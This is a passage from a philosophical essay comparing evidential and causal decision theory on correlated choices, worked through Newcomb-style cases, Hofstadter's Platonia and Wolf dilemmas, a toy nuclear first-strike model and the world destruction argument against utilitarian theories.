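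Eells and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought an agent could learn what she believes and wants by deliberating, just before she acts. According to Jeffrey, a prisoner who knows her preference at the end of deliberation knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting. Schwarz objects that this knowledge comes too late. If an agent is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no further bad news, but she has already made up her mind, and the expected utility of abstaining is undefined because it is conditional on something she is sure won't happen. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

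The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation can also stall. An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem starts out undecided, then leans towards taking one box because doing so would be good news. As she grows surer of what she will do, she learns about her own inclinations, and her choice becomes weaker evidence of what was predicted. With the usual prizes, the options tie once δ has dropped to 0.001, and she stops there, almost sure of taking one box.

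Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop thinking just because the options are tied. Her choice still carries some information, so she can learn more by examining her attitudes further. If she does, δ drops below 0.001 and taking both boxes becomes the better option. In his model she ends up certain to take both, and EDT then agrees with CDT.

Huttegger limits this result to agents who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept. An agent who suspects that something else influences her choice can't screen it off by introspection. The two leaders might share a habit of mind that neither has noticed, or both be exhausted after a week of crisis meetings. Her launch would then remain evidence of his. But the more she explains her choice by such influences, the less she can regard it as the result of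 her own reasons.

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Schwarz goes further and denies that rational agents need this knowledge. An agent must choose the act with the highest expected utility given her beliefs and desires, but she could do so reliably without knowing what they are.

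Schwarz gives a version of the smoking case in which a gene causes so strong a desire to smoke that anyone who has it would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have cancer. One agent doesn't know that she lacks the gene. Her desire to smoke is weak, but she can't tell how strong it is. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would show that she doesn't have it, so under EDT she should abstain just to get that good news. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, EDT still leads to the bad advice that the tickle defence was meant to explain away.

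### The causal theorist's case

If some evidence does survive, a causal theorist will say that it shouldn't count. Her argument, applied to the head of government, has four premises:

1. The head of government's choice has no influence on whether her rival launches.
2. If he launches, launching serves her aims better than refraining.
3. If he doesn't launch, launching still serves her aims better than refraining.
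4. If one act is better than another in every state, and the choice doesn't influence which state is actual, she should choose the better act.

It follows that she should launch. Many leaders would deny that launching is better even if the other side holds back, and without that premise there is no dominance argument. But if an agent's aims do make the catastrophic act better either way, an evidentialist who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject the principle of dominance in the last premise. The evidentialist holds that dominance settles the matter only if the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent performs, and that it isn't enough for the act to have no influence on the state.

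Lewis thought this turned decision-making into managing the news. In a passage Dohrn quotes in *Egan and Agents*, he compares the evidentialist to an ostrich, who declines something good even though this does nothing to prevent something bad. Dohrn illustrates the charge with an example from the philosopher Huw Price, in which the bodily state that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Eating chocolate is a sign of a coming migraine but not a cause, so a migraine sufferer who gives it up loses the pleasure and has just as many migraines.

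Dohrn explains what he thinks has gone wrong. To compare her options, the migraine sufferer must imagine eating the chocolate and imagine refusing it, and treat each as good evidence about her condition. But her condition is already settled. If a migraine is coming, imagining that she refuses would reassure her wrongly, and if none is coming, imagining that she eats would alarm her wrongly. Whichever is true, one side of her comparison misleads her. (He doesn't think CDT is safe from the ostrich charge either, since it can tell an agent to ignore what her act would reveal about its effects on her.)

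In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore defends a game-theoretic version of Thomas Hobbes's view that rational cooperation doesn't require people to be nice. Elsewhere he calls arguments like Hofstadter's the "fallacy of the twins". He grants that two rational people with the same problem will reach the same conclusion, but denies that each may therefore ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. To find the rational choice, a player must ask what she would gain by departing from a proposed choice while the other player keeps to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, only defection passes that test. If the twins couldn't choose differently from each other, the game would have two possible outcomes instead of four and would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

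This is a strong objection to deriving cooperation from rationality alone, but a weaker one against an evidentialist who relies on statistical likeness. She includes the outcomes in which the players choose differently, and gives them their probabilities conditional on each of her choices. Binmore's test holds the other player's choice fixed while she varies her own, and the two sides disagree about whether she should do that.

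### Who ends up richer

The evidentialist's best-known reply is the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis answered. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have turned it into an argument. In Newcomb's problem, everyone can see in advance that taking one box has the higher average return, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

A causal theorist answers that this compares people who faced different situations. Whether the opaque box was empty or full, people who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than people who took only the opaque one. One-boxers do well because their opaque box is usually full. The prisoner's dilemma invites a similar answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the dilemma shows a conflict between individual and group rationality, in which the members of a group may all end up worse off because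 each rationally pursued her own interest. A causal theorist can therefore accept that pairs of causal reasoners do badly without accepting that either reasoner chose wrongly.

DiGiovanni favours taking one box, but he doubts that one-boxers would get richer in general. A causal reasoner who expects to meet a predictor can commit beforehand to taking one box, because the commitment will influence the prediction. Committing doesn't help someone who learns of the prediction only after it was made, or who has had no earlier contact with the agent she resembles. The head of government is in that position if her rival can't observe any commitment she makes.

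Isaacs and Levinstein argue against the reply with a case in which evidential reasoners pay for good news and get nothing else. Captors toss a fair coin out of John's sight. They will torture him if it lands tails and release him if it lands heads. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later round shows red too. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

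Counting red lights shows why paying would be good news. Suppose 200 prisoners never pay and 200 always pay, and in each group half are tortured and half are released.

| | Red lights seen by the 100 who will be tortured | Red lights seen by the 100 who will be released | Chance that a red light means torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Always pay | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

Rigging the device adds a red light only when the rounds would otherwise have gone red, then green. That happens to nine prisoners in each column, so the 18 extra red lights are not evidence about the coin, and adding them makes a red light weaker evidence of torture. Given that John pays, the red light he sees is more likely to be one of the extra ones, and his probability of torture is 3.3 percentage points lower. If he cares enough about avoiding torture, EDT recommends paying.

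Yet the captors torture half of each group. Those who pay are no safer and a dollar or two poorer, so here the question "why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT. Under CDT and FDT, John should keep his money, because neither his act nor his decision procedure has any bearing on how the coin landed.

Some philosophers would dispute the probabilities, because they think seeing red "now" should tell John only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, with a second coin deciding the order. John then never has the same experience twice, and the figures are still 90% and 86.7%. He can't use the tickle defence either, because the evidence comes from what he actually does on seeing red, and no inclination he notices beforehand replaces it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably give better advice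 if it allowed only acts that still look best to an agent who is sure she will choose them, but they reject this restriction because it sometimes rules out every option.

They distinguish John's case from one in which an evidential agent pays $1 not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box. Once she saw the contents, her choice would no longer be evidence about them, and she would take both boxes whatever she saw. So before looking, she expects the opaque box to be empty if she looks and full if she doesn't. Paying may be awkward for EDT, but it at least stops her from later making a choice she now regards as worse. By contrast, John has no later decision that depends on the light. Wells makes a related complaint in *Evidence and Rationalization*, that under EDT a student who ought to study can sometimes make it the case that she ought not to.

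The ostrich case is a serious objection to EDT as a complete theory of rational choice. It is a weaker objection to the idea that correlated choices matter, since Isaacs and Levinstein point out that one can take one box for reasons other than managing the news. Payers and non-payers are tortured equally often, whereas people who cooperate with their psychological twins have partners who cooperate more often. The head of government can ask whether leaders who refrain face fewer launches, provided she compares leaders who know what she knows. They do across all the pairs in the earlier example, but not among hawkish leaders.

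### An exact copy and a merely similar person

Against an exact copy, screening off gives an evidentialist no reason to defect. As long as she thinks she might make either choice, she is certain that her copy will match whichever one she makes, so δ is 1. Learning about her motives can change how likely she thinks they both are to cooperate, but it can't make a mismatch possible, so she should cooperate in the million-dollar dilemma.

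A causal theorist must defend defecting against that copy, even though she is certain that both will then get only $1,000. Suppose she is 99% confident that the copy will defect. She values cooperating at 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, and defecting at $11,000. But if she learned that she had cooperated, she would expect to receive $1,000,000. She has to say that this expectation is irrelevant because her cooperating wouldn't cause the copy to cooperate, and that she should compare her options partly by outcomes she is sure will never occur.

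An evidentialist facing someone merely similar to her must estimate how much more likely that person is to act if she does, given everything she already knows about her own motives and how far her deliberation has gone. The causal theorist has an easier task. She can also use her own inclinations as evidence about the other person, but she then holds the resulting estimate fixed when she compares her options. Suppose the head of government knows that she is hawkish. If nothing else links the leaders, then under either theory she expects the other to launch with 75% probability whatever she does. If the other leader is still two percentage points more likely to launch if she launches, a causal theorist ignores the difference, while an evidentialist must work out whether it outweighs what she expects to gain by launching.

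## When correlated choices lower the value of a catastrophic act

A difference of two percentage points in the chance that another leader will launch may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how good or bad that launch would be by the deciding leader's standards. If she would welcome it, the correlation gives her another reason to act.

### Adding up the acts of similar agents

Suppose an agent and N other agents are each considering an act of the same kind, and none of them can influence the others. Let v be the value to the first agent of acting rather than refraining, and let w_j be the value to her of agent j acting rather than refraining. Both values are measured by her aims, so w_j can be negative even if agent j expects the act to do a great deal of good.

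Suppose also that these worths add up. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls such values additively separable. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to compromise with the values of distant correlated agents because doing so is evidence that they do the same. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) set out its practical implications. Treutlein assumes that the agents live in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another, so no agent's act changes what another's achieves. He warns that values generally don't add up when agents can interact. They also don't add up for someone who cares about average rather than total happiness.

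If they do add up, EDT assigns these values to the agent's options, where Σ means a sum over all the other agents:

Acting: v + Σ P(j acts | she acts) × w_j

Refraining: Σ P(j acts | she refrains) × w_j

For each agent j, the difference between the two probabilities is δ_j, the evidential weight of her choice. Subtracting the value of refraining from the value of acting leaves:

v + Σ δ_j × w_j

She should act if this is positive and refrain if it is negative. Under CDT, she holds everyone else's probability of acting fixed, so the sum disappears and she should act whenever v is positive.

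Suppose that each of the others' acts is worth as much to her as her own. Every w_j then equals v, and the difference becomes v × (1 + Σ δ_j). As long as no δ_j is negative, the factor in brackets is at least 1, so correlation can increase the size of the difference but cannot change its sign. With 100 other agents and a δ of 0.1 for each, the factor is 11, so an act worth 10 counts as 110 and an act worth −10 counts as −110.

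Leslie imagines a symmetrical universe in which he and his double each commit a murder, and each thereby makes a second murder certain. This gives someone who thinks murder wrong more reason not to commit one, but it gives someone who thinks both killings justified more reason to go ahead. So similarity alone is no argument against a catastrophic act. Asking "what if everyone like me did this?" will restrain an agent only if some of the others' acts would be bad by her own standards.

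The correlated acts could be bad in three ways. The act may do good when one agent performs it but harm when several do. The other agents may have opposed aims, as when believers in rival moral theories would each destroy what the other wants to preserve. Or they may have accepted a bad argument for the act in circumstances that don't justify it.

Any of these can reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent's own act is worth 10 to her, there are 100 others, δ is 0.1 for each, and each of their acts costs her 2. Acting then compares with refraining as follows:

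10 + 100 × 0.1 × (−2) = −10

Her own act still gains her 10. But if she performs it, she should expect ten more of the others to act than if she refrains, and the loss of 2 from each of those acts adds up to 20, which is more than she gains. She would break even if δ were 0.05, and at 0.04 she could still expect a net gain of 2.

Correlation lowers the value of acting only when it is with agents whose acts would do harm. Suppose 50 of the 100 would each add 1 to her total by acting and the other 50 would each subtract 2. If δ is 0.2 for the helpful agents and 0.05 for the harmful ones, acting is worth 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 more than refraining. If the two values of δ are swapped, the difference is 10 + 2.5 − 20 = −7.5.

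Here, as in Treutlein's model, when there are very many agents, what a player contributes to her own aims becomes negligible beside what all the others contribute. If a million others' acts would each lower her payoff by 2, an act worth 10 to her is no longer worth doing once δ exceeds five in a million. This apparently powerful argument for restraint relies on a correlation too small to measure, as does Leslie's one-minute version of the prisoner's dilemma.

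### Acts that help only if one agent performs them

The formula also assumes that w_j stays the same however many agents act, which isn't true of many catastrophic acts. A leader who orders a single nuclear strike may see it as a grim success, while two strikes are a disaster for everyone. Hofstadter defines a defection in similar terms, as an act that tempts each person because it benefits them when only a few do it, but leaves everyone worse off when everybody does it.

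In such cases, the agent's act may have great value if nobody else acts and negative value if one other person does, so there is no single v to put into the formula. For each possible number of other actors, she has to work out how well acting and refraining would each turn out, then weight each result by the probability of that number given that choice.

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a pure case of correlated choices lowering the value of an act. An oil trillionaire, Platonia, writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and invites each to send a telegram. If exactly one of them does, the sender wins a billion dollars; otherwise nobody wins anything. The twenty may not contact one another or agree to share the money.

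If they all reason alike and reach a definite answer, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and the prize is lost either way. Hofstadter's solution is for each of them to roll a die and send a telegram only if a particular face comes up. If each of N people sends one with probability p, the chance that exactly one arrives is:

N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

The chance of exactly one telegram is greatest when p is 1/N. With twenty people and twenty-sided dice, that chance is about 38%, so each player has a little under a 2% chance of winning the billion. With more players, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/e, just under 37%.

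A player whose die comes up wrong will be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter answers that if she sends one, she never decided to abide by the die. An evidential reasoner has a further reason to abide by it, because ignoring a bad roll would be evidence that others are ignoring theirs, in which case the prize is almost certainly lost.

Someone contemplating a catastrophic act could be in a similar position to Platonia's thinkers. Suppose twenty people each believe that one limited disaster would frighten governments into preventing a far larger one, but that two or more would bring about a general collapse. They have less reason than Platonia's thinkers to each act with a probability of one in twenty, because two or more disasters would make the world worse, whereas two or more telegrams only mean that nobody wins the prize.

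Let g be the gain if exactly one of them acts and h the loss if two or more do. The probability with the highest expected value is then:

p = g / (gN + h(N − 1))

When h is zero, the best probability of acting is Hofstadter's 1/N. For 20 people with h ten times g, it is 1 in 210, and the expected gain is only about 5% of g. If each acted with a probability of 1 in 20 instead, there would be a 26% chance that two or more of them acted, and the expected loss would be 2.3 times g. They must also know how many of them there are. If there are 200 and each acts with a probability of 1 in 210, the expected loss is about 2.1 times g. So a person who isn't sure how many others share her plan gives up almost nothing by dropping it and avoids the risk of a large loss.

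Hofstadter tested how real people behave in a game of this kind by offering the readers of *Scientific American* a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Each reader could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the rules carefully, and calculated that the best policy for that many players was for each player to roll a die with 6,667 faces and enter once if a particular face came up. The expected prize would then have been nearly $520,000.

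More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The prize shrank to practically nothing. A few readers wrote that they had rolled dice and dropped out. But many of those who sent enormous numbers told Hofstadter they were fairly sure they would win, not realising that dozens of others had had the same idea. An agent who relies on similar people to recognise their similarity should therefore expect many of them to miss it, even when a magazine has just explained it to them.

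### Wolf's dilemma and reverberant doubt

In the Platonia dilemma, the best outcome is for exactly one person to act. Hofstadter's friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf, invented a game in which one person acting is enough to hurt everyone who doesn't. Twenty people from the same high school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing.

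Pushing is worth $100 whatever the others do. Refraining is worth $1,000 times the probability that nobody else pushes, so a player should refrain if that probability is above 0.1. An evidential reasoner uses the probability given that she refrains, and a causal reasoner uses her overall estimate. If the nineteen others choose independently, and each refrains with probability r, the chance that they all refrain is r multiplied by itself nineteen times:

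| Chance that each other player refrains | Chance that all nineteen refrain | Expected value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | $826 |
| 95% | 38% | $377 |
| 90% | 14% | $135 |
| 88.6% | 10% | $100 |
| 80% | 1.4% | $14 |

Each of the others must therefore refrain with a probability above about 0.886. Most groups of twenty strangers would struggle to meet that standard if they chose independently, but classmates' choices may be correlated. Suppose the class is equally likely to be steady, in which case 99% of its members refrain, or jumpy, in which case 61% do. On average 80% refrain, as in the bottom row of the table. But the chance that all nineteen refrain is 41% instead of 1.4%, because in a steady class they probably all will. That is high enough for even a causal reasoner to refrain. If the player also treats her own restraint as evidence that the class is steady, the chance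 rises to 51%.

When the total value is the sum of the values of each agent's choice, only the correlations between the agent's own choice and each of the others' choices matter. In Wolf's dilemma, the correlations among the others' choices also matter, and in this example they matter more.

Wolf said he would push without a qualm, even if the other players were all logicians. Hofstadter at first thought it obvious that one should refrain, but then he noticed how a player could talk herself out of it. She realises that one person in twenty might waver, and this makes her waver a little too. But if she is wavering, the others probably are as well, which is much worse than one person wavering. It now seems likely that somebody will push, so pushing starts to look sensible, and she must assume that everybody has reasoned the same way. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt. He thinks clever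 players may be more vulnerable to it than slow ones because they see the danger sooner.

The slide toward pushing contains a mistake, given Wolf's payoffs. If everyone has a 5% chance of pushing, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other nineteen will push, but refraining is still worth an expected $377 and pushing only $100. So the likelihood that somebody else will push is not a good enough reason to push. A player who calculates correctly will ignore doubts of this size and can expect other correct calculators to do the same.

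Restraint in Wolf's dilemma survives until each player's chance of pushing the button passes 11.4%, then collapses. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be more fragile. In the online discussion *hofstadters superrationality*, one commenter says that the slightest disturbance to universal cooperation leads everyone to defect.

Hofstadter also contrasts the prisoner, who is tempted to defect because she hopes the other will choose differently, with the player in Wolf's dilemma, who is tempted to push because she fears that somebody else will.

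Whether restraint holds also depends on how much damage one person can do. Hofstadter describes a grimmer version in which each of twenty players has a revolver at her head. Pushing the button carries a one in ten chance of death. If N people refrain, each of them has a one in N² chance. A sole refrainer is certain to die, but if four refrain, each faces a risk of one in sixteen, which is already better than pushing, so a player needs to expect only three others to refrain. If all twenty refrain, the risk is one in 400. Even if each of the others pushes with a probability of one half, her risk from refraining is about 1%, against 10% from pushing. Mutual restraint is much easier to sustain when it can tolerate a few defectors, which it can't when one defector has a weapon that can ruin everyone.

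### A nuclear first strike

Decades before Hofstadter, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how reverberant doubt might start a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side came to fear what the other feared, and whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

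The head of government's decision can have the same structure as Wolf's dilemma. Suppose she values the four possible outcomes as follows, and that, as before, neither side could react to the other's launch in time:

| | Rival holds | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| She holds | 0 | −120 |
| She strikes | −40 | −100 |

She would rather that nobody struck. Striking alone costs 40, since she would have started a nuclear war. But if her rival is going to strike, she does better by striking too, because she destroys some of his missiles before he can fire them. If she thinks there is a probability p that he will strike, CDT values her options like this:

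Striking: −100p − 40(1 − p)

Holding: −120p

Striking is better once p exceeds two thirds. If she puts p at 0.7, striking is worth −82 and holding is worth −84, so CDT narrowly recommends striking.

Now suppose that the leaders are alike, and that her rival is 90% likely to strike if she does and 50% likely if she holds. These figures average to the earlier 0.7 if she thinks she is equally likely to strike or hold. EDT values striking at −100 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = −94 and holding at −120 × 0.5 = −60, so it recommends holding.

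The 34-point gap has two parts. Against a rival who is only 50% likely to strike, striking would leave her 10 points worse off than holding. The other 24 points arise because her strike is evidence that he is 40 percentage points more likely to strike, and his strike leaves her 60 points worse off if she has struck too.

This margin depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If she is equally likely to strike or hold, and her overall estimate of the probability of an attack stays at 0.7, she should hold as long as δ is above about 0.022. This threshold is low because the two options were nearly tied under CDT. Even so, a difference of two percentage points, which might remain after each leader has accounted for what she knows about herself, would fall just short. If her overall estimate is 0.9, δ must exceed 0.156. Above about 0.92, no correlation would be strong enough to make holding the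 better choice, because her rival would be very likely to strike even if she held.

The causal reasoner's narrow preference for striking is unstable because her estimate of her rival depends partly on what she expects to do herself. Suppose she is undecided, puts his chance of striking at 0.7 and begins to lean towards striking. Her leaning is evidence of how people like her respond to the crisis, so her estimate rises towards 0.9, where striking beats holding by 14 points instead of 2. If she had started out 60% likely to hold, her estimate would have been 0.66, just under the threshold. She would then have leaned towards holding, and her estimate would have fallen towards 0.5, where holding wins by 10. Reverberant doubt can therefore arise within one mind. CDT endorses whichever choice she drifts towards, although she expects −60 if she ends up holding and −94 if she ends up striking. Under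 EDT, she compares those two values directly.

Schelling's multiplier comes from each leader reasoning about what the other is thinking, and it doesn't require any correlation between their choices. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each leader will attack through accident or madness. Otherwise, each will attack only if they estimate that the chance of being attacked is above their own limit. If each knows that the other's limit is two thirds, as in the table, a 10% danger is far too low to provoke either of them, and it stays at 10% however many times each thinks about the other's thoughts.

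But suppose neither knows the other's limit and each thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A rival who puts the chance of an attack at 10% then has a 10% chance of striking out of fear. Combining this with the chance of accident or madness brings the estimate to 19%. A rival who puts the chance at 19% is more likely to strike, so the estimate rises to 27%, then 34%. The eleventh figure is 69%, which is past the head of government's own limit. The doubt grows only when the leaders don't know how much fear the other can stand. They are equally clever in both versions, so intelligence alone doesn't make the doubt grow, though Hofstadter's remark about clever players might suggest that it does.

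Governments can act on this without settling which decision theory is right. A Cold War strategist quoted by the Hudson Institute argued that a country confident that its enemy won't exploit its weakness can safely hold back, and that the enemy, knowing this, will be less quick to attack. But if both sides are vulnerable to a first strike, a minor crisis or an accident could set off the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

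The head of government in the example is vulnerable because being struck while holding means a loss of 120 instead of 100. Suppose she puts her missiles where a surprise attack can't destroy most of them, which reduces the loss from being struck while holding to 105. She would then have to think an attack 89% likely for striking to be the better choice under CDT. At her original estimate of 70%, she would hold under either theory.

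### Whether rival governments are alike enough

Hofstadter wrote about superrationality with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. He thought the world was full of opposed but almost interchangeable belief systems whose holders couldn't see the symmetry, and he considered the superpowers the most dangerous example. The physicist Victor Weisskopf told him that the world's deepest problems came from leaders being unable to see that the relationship between the superpowers was symmetrical. The huge numbers people submitted to his lottery reminded Hofstadter of the arms race, in which both sides built arsenals so large that experts could no longer say which was bigger.

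He also reprints a 1960 Bill Mauldin cartoon in which two men lie in guillotines, each holding the rope that keeps the blade off the other's neck. If one lets go, the other dies and drops his rope, which kills the first man too. The cartoon illustrates nuclear deterrence well, but not superrationality, because letting go causes the second death and so a causal reasoner would also hold on. Correlation matters only when a leader thinks she might be able to attack without suffering retaliation.

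Leslie says more cautiously that two nations on the brink of nuclear war "might be" in a prisoner's dilemma if each fears a first strike against its missile silos, even while their heads of state are talking by television. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of his later book on human extinction, lists the prisoner's dilemma among the "risks from philosophy" that he discusses there. On the payoffs in the table, the leaders aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since each prefers mutual restraint to striking alone. They would be if each valued a successful surprise attack more than peace. Reassurance about the other side would then no longer be enough to make a causal reasoner hold, so the case for restraint would depend more on the correlation.

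Hofstadter's symmetry gives a leader evidence about the other government's choice only if the two governments' decisions are still correlated given what she already knows. Both are more likely to strike in a severe crisis than in a mild one, so their decisions look strongly correlated across crises. But she already knows how severe this crisis is, which screens off that part of the correlation. The same goes for published doctrine and the weapons each side is known to have.

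The remaining question is how someone with this training, under this pressure, makes a decision that could go either way. Leaders could really be alike in this respect. Leslie's point about military academies applies, and so does Hofstadter's about symmetry, provided it concerns how frightened people weigh the risk of being struck first. But there are also reasons to expect a weak link. Leaders have different advisers and receive different intelligence, and one may have just seen a false alarm that the other knows nothing about. A government's decision also passes through several people, so a leader's private reasoning is evidence about her rival's final order only to the extent that each leader's reasoning determines their own government's decision.

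We can't estimate δ from the Cold War. Neither superpower launched a first strike, but their matching choices are no sign of a correlation if each was very unlikely to strike anyway. An estimate would require cases in which a government did strike and we could see what its rival had independently decided, and no such cases exist.

During the Cold War, some people argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The correlation between the two countries' choices was zero, however similar their governments were, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to launch. Any evidential case for restraint would have had to rest on other agents, such as later governments with a temporary lead over a rival, and on whether their attacks would have been bad by the attacker's own standards.

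Hofstadter speculates that survival may settle whether it is rational to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps the galaxy has had many civilisations, and the ones that lasted were those whose members found it rational to cooperate. But such civilisations could have lasted for other reasons, and a planet of causal reasoners with well-protected missiles might survive just as long. If believing in superrationality did help a civilisation survive, that would show that the belief is useful, which Lewis could accept without thinking it true.

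Leslie himself warns against assuming too readily that others will do what one does. He thinks that urging people to rise against a tyrant on the ground that everyone like them will rise too is often very poor and immoral advice. A leader who holds because she trusts her resemblance to her rival runs a similar risk. Suppose she believes the 90% and 50% figures, but her rival is in fact 70% likely to strike whatever she does. Holding then gives her an expected −84, while striking would have given her −82. If he is 90% likely to strike whatever she does, holding gives her −108 and striking −94. The opposite mistake can be worse. If she strikes because she thinks he is 70% likely to strike whatever she does, when the 90% and 50% figures are correct, she gets −94 instead of −60. On these payoffs, a leader who thinks the three cases are about equally likely does better to hold.

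## Destroying the world for the sake of one's values

Both leaders in the nuclear crisis would prefer that nobody launch. Someone who wants to end the world because of a moral theory is harder to restrain, since by her standards the catastrophe is the good outcome.

The usual example is negative utilitarianism. In its strict form, an act is right if and only if no alternative would result in less total suffering. If everyone were dead, nobody would suffer. In 1955 the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this as a problem for his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to outweigh. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, aimed at negative utilitarianism. He argued that the theory is implausible because it would make it right to kill everyone painlessly if someone could, and doing so would be wrong.

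Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes several variants of the argument. In one, the world has become a paradise where only a little mild suffering remains, such as an occasional stubbed toe, and negative utilitarianism still makes it right to kill everyone. Knutsson points out that the objection is partly about violence. Critics who use it complain that the theory gives suffering too much weight, and they also portray its followers as dangerous fanatics.

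Many of these critics favour traditional utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would leave a greater total of happiness minus suffering. Knutsson replies that their theory has a similar problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings or sentient machines whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described a similar argument in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's.

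A traditional utilitarian might answer that her theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson objects that she would have to explain how to count situations, and that some situations are a problem only for her theory. If the replacements had more suffering than the people they replaced, but so much more happiness that total well-being rose, a traditional utilitarian should kill and replace everyone and a negative utilitarian should not. He finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism requires, because killing to prevent harm is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public.

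These examples are not very similar to destroying the world. The police officer protects people other than the one he shoots, and most of the people a world destroyer kills would want to go on living. But Knutsson doesn't need this comparison for his main conclusion that world destruction gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. A critic who rejects both theories can use world destruction as an objection to each. For someone who accepts one of them, the remaining question is whether her own aims could give her a reason not to destroy the world.

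### An opponent with the same idea

If a negative utilitarian is sure she could kill everyone on her planet, and she follows CDT, her moral theory gives her no reason to refrain. Under EDT, she must also ask what her act would be evidence of about other people who are willing to do whatever their moral theory requires, including those whose theory is opposed to hers.

The argument works only if such people exist and have similar options. Hardly anyone on Earth could kill everyone, and only one person could succeed. But Oesterheld thinks we probably live in a universe so large that it contains many civilisations we will never observe or affect. On some of their planets, a traditional utilitarian may have the means to kill and replace everyone. The negative utilitarian must also care about what happens there, which she does if she counts suffering wherever it occurs.

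The argument also requires her opponents to reason as she does. They disagree with her about which outcome is best, but both sides have to get from "this outcome is best" to "so I will kill everyone to bring it about", and that step is the same whichever outcome they favor. If she takes it, that is evidence that people like her take it, whatever they value. Her choice must also give her evidence she didn't already have. Like the leader who knows she is hawkish, she may have already learned most of what she could learn from her choice by noticing how much the idea appeals to her.

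Finally, her opponents' acts must cost her values more than her own act would gain. Suppose each planet contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that a traditional utilitarian could replace its inhabitants with a much larger population:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Value to a negative utilitarian | Value to a traditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the planet alone | 110 | 10 | −10 | 100 |
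| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 220 | 110 | −110 | 110 |

Killing everyone has a value of 10 for the negative utilitarian and -100 for the traditional utilitarian. Killing and replacing everyone has a value of 10 for the traditional utilitarian and -100 for the negative utilitarian. Each would give up her own act if doing so prevented one of the other's acts. Neither can prevent anything on the other's planet, but if their choices are correlated, each one's refraining is evidence that the other refrains.

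Oesterheld introduces ECL with a similar exchange. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it further, for a gain of 1 by her values, or build a happy and interesting society, for a gain of 100 by the values of agents elsewhere. Another agent, elsewhere, cares mainly about art and lives in a world full of both art and misery, where she could easily relieve the misery. If the two think alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's. In the world destruction case, the agents only have to avoid damaging what the others value.

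### Two camps of equal size

Suppose there are two camps with opposed values, each containing 1,000 agents besides the one who is deciding. Every extreme act gains the agent's own camp 10 and costs the other camp 100, and these amounts add up. Let δ be 0.2 between members of the same camp and 0.05 between members of different camps. Under EDT, acting compares with refraining as follows:

10 + 1,000 × 0.2 × 10 − 1,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 10 + 2,000 − 5,000 = −2,990

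She should refrain. Her own act is worth 10 and is evidence of 200 more acts by her allies, but it is also evidence of 50 more by her opponents, which would do more harm than her act and her allies' acts would do good. If δ between the camps were 0.01, acting would be better by 1,010. Acting and refraining are equally good when this δ is 0.0201, just over a tenth of the correlation within her camp.

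With a million agents in each camp, the totals would be about a thousand times larger, but the threshold would still be about a tenth. Adding agents multiplies the allies' acts as much as the opponents' acts, so once there are many of both, only the ratio of the two correlations matters. Restraint is better when the correlation across camps, divided by the correlation within a camp, is greater than the gain from an act divided by the loss it causes the other side. An agent with no allies and a single opponent should refrain if δ between the two is above 0.1, since correlation within a camp doesn't matter in her case.

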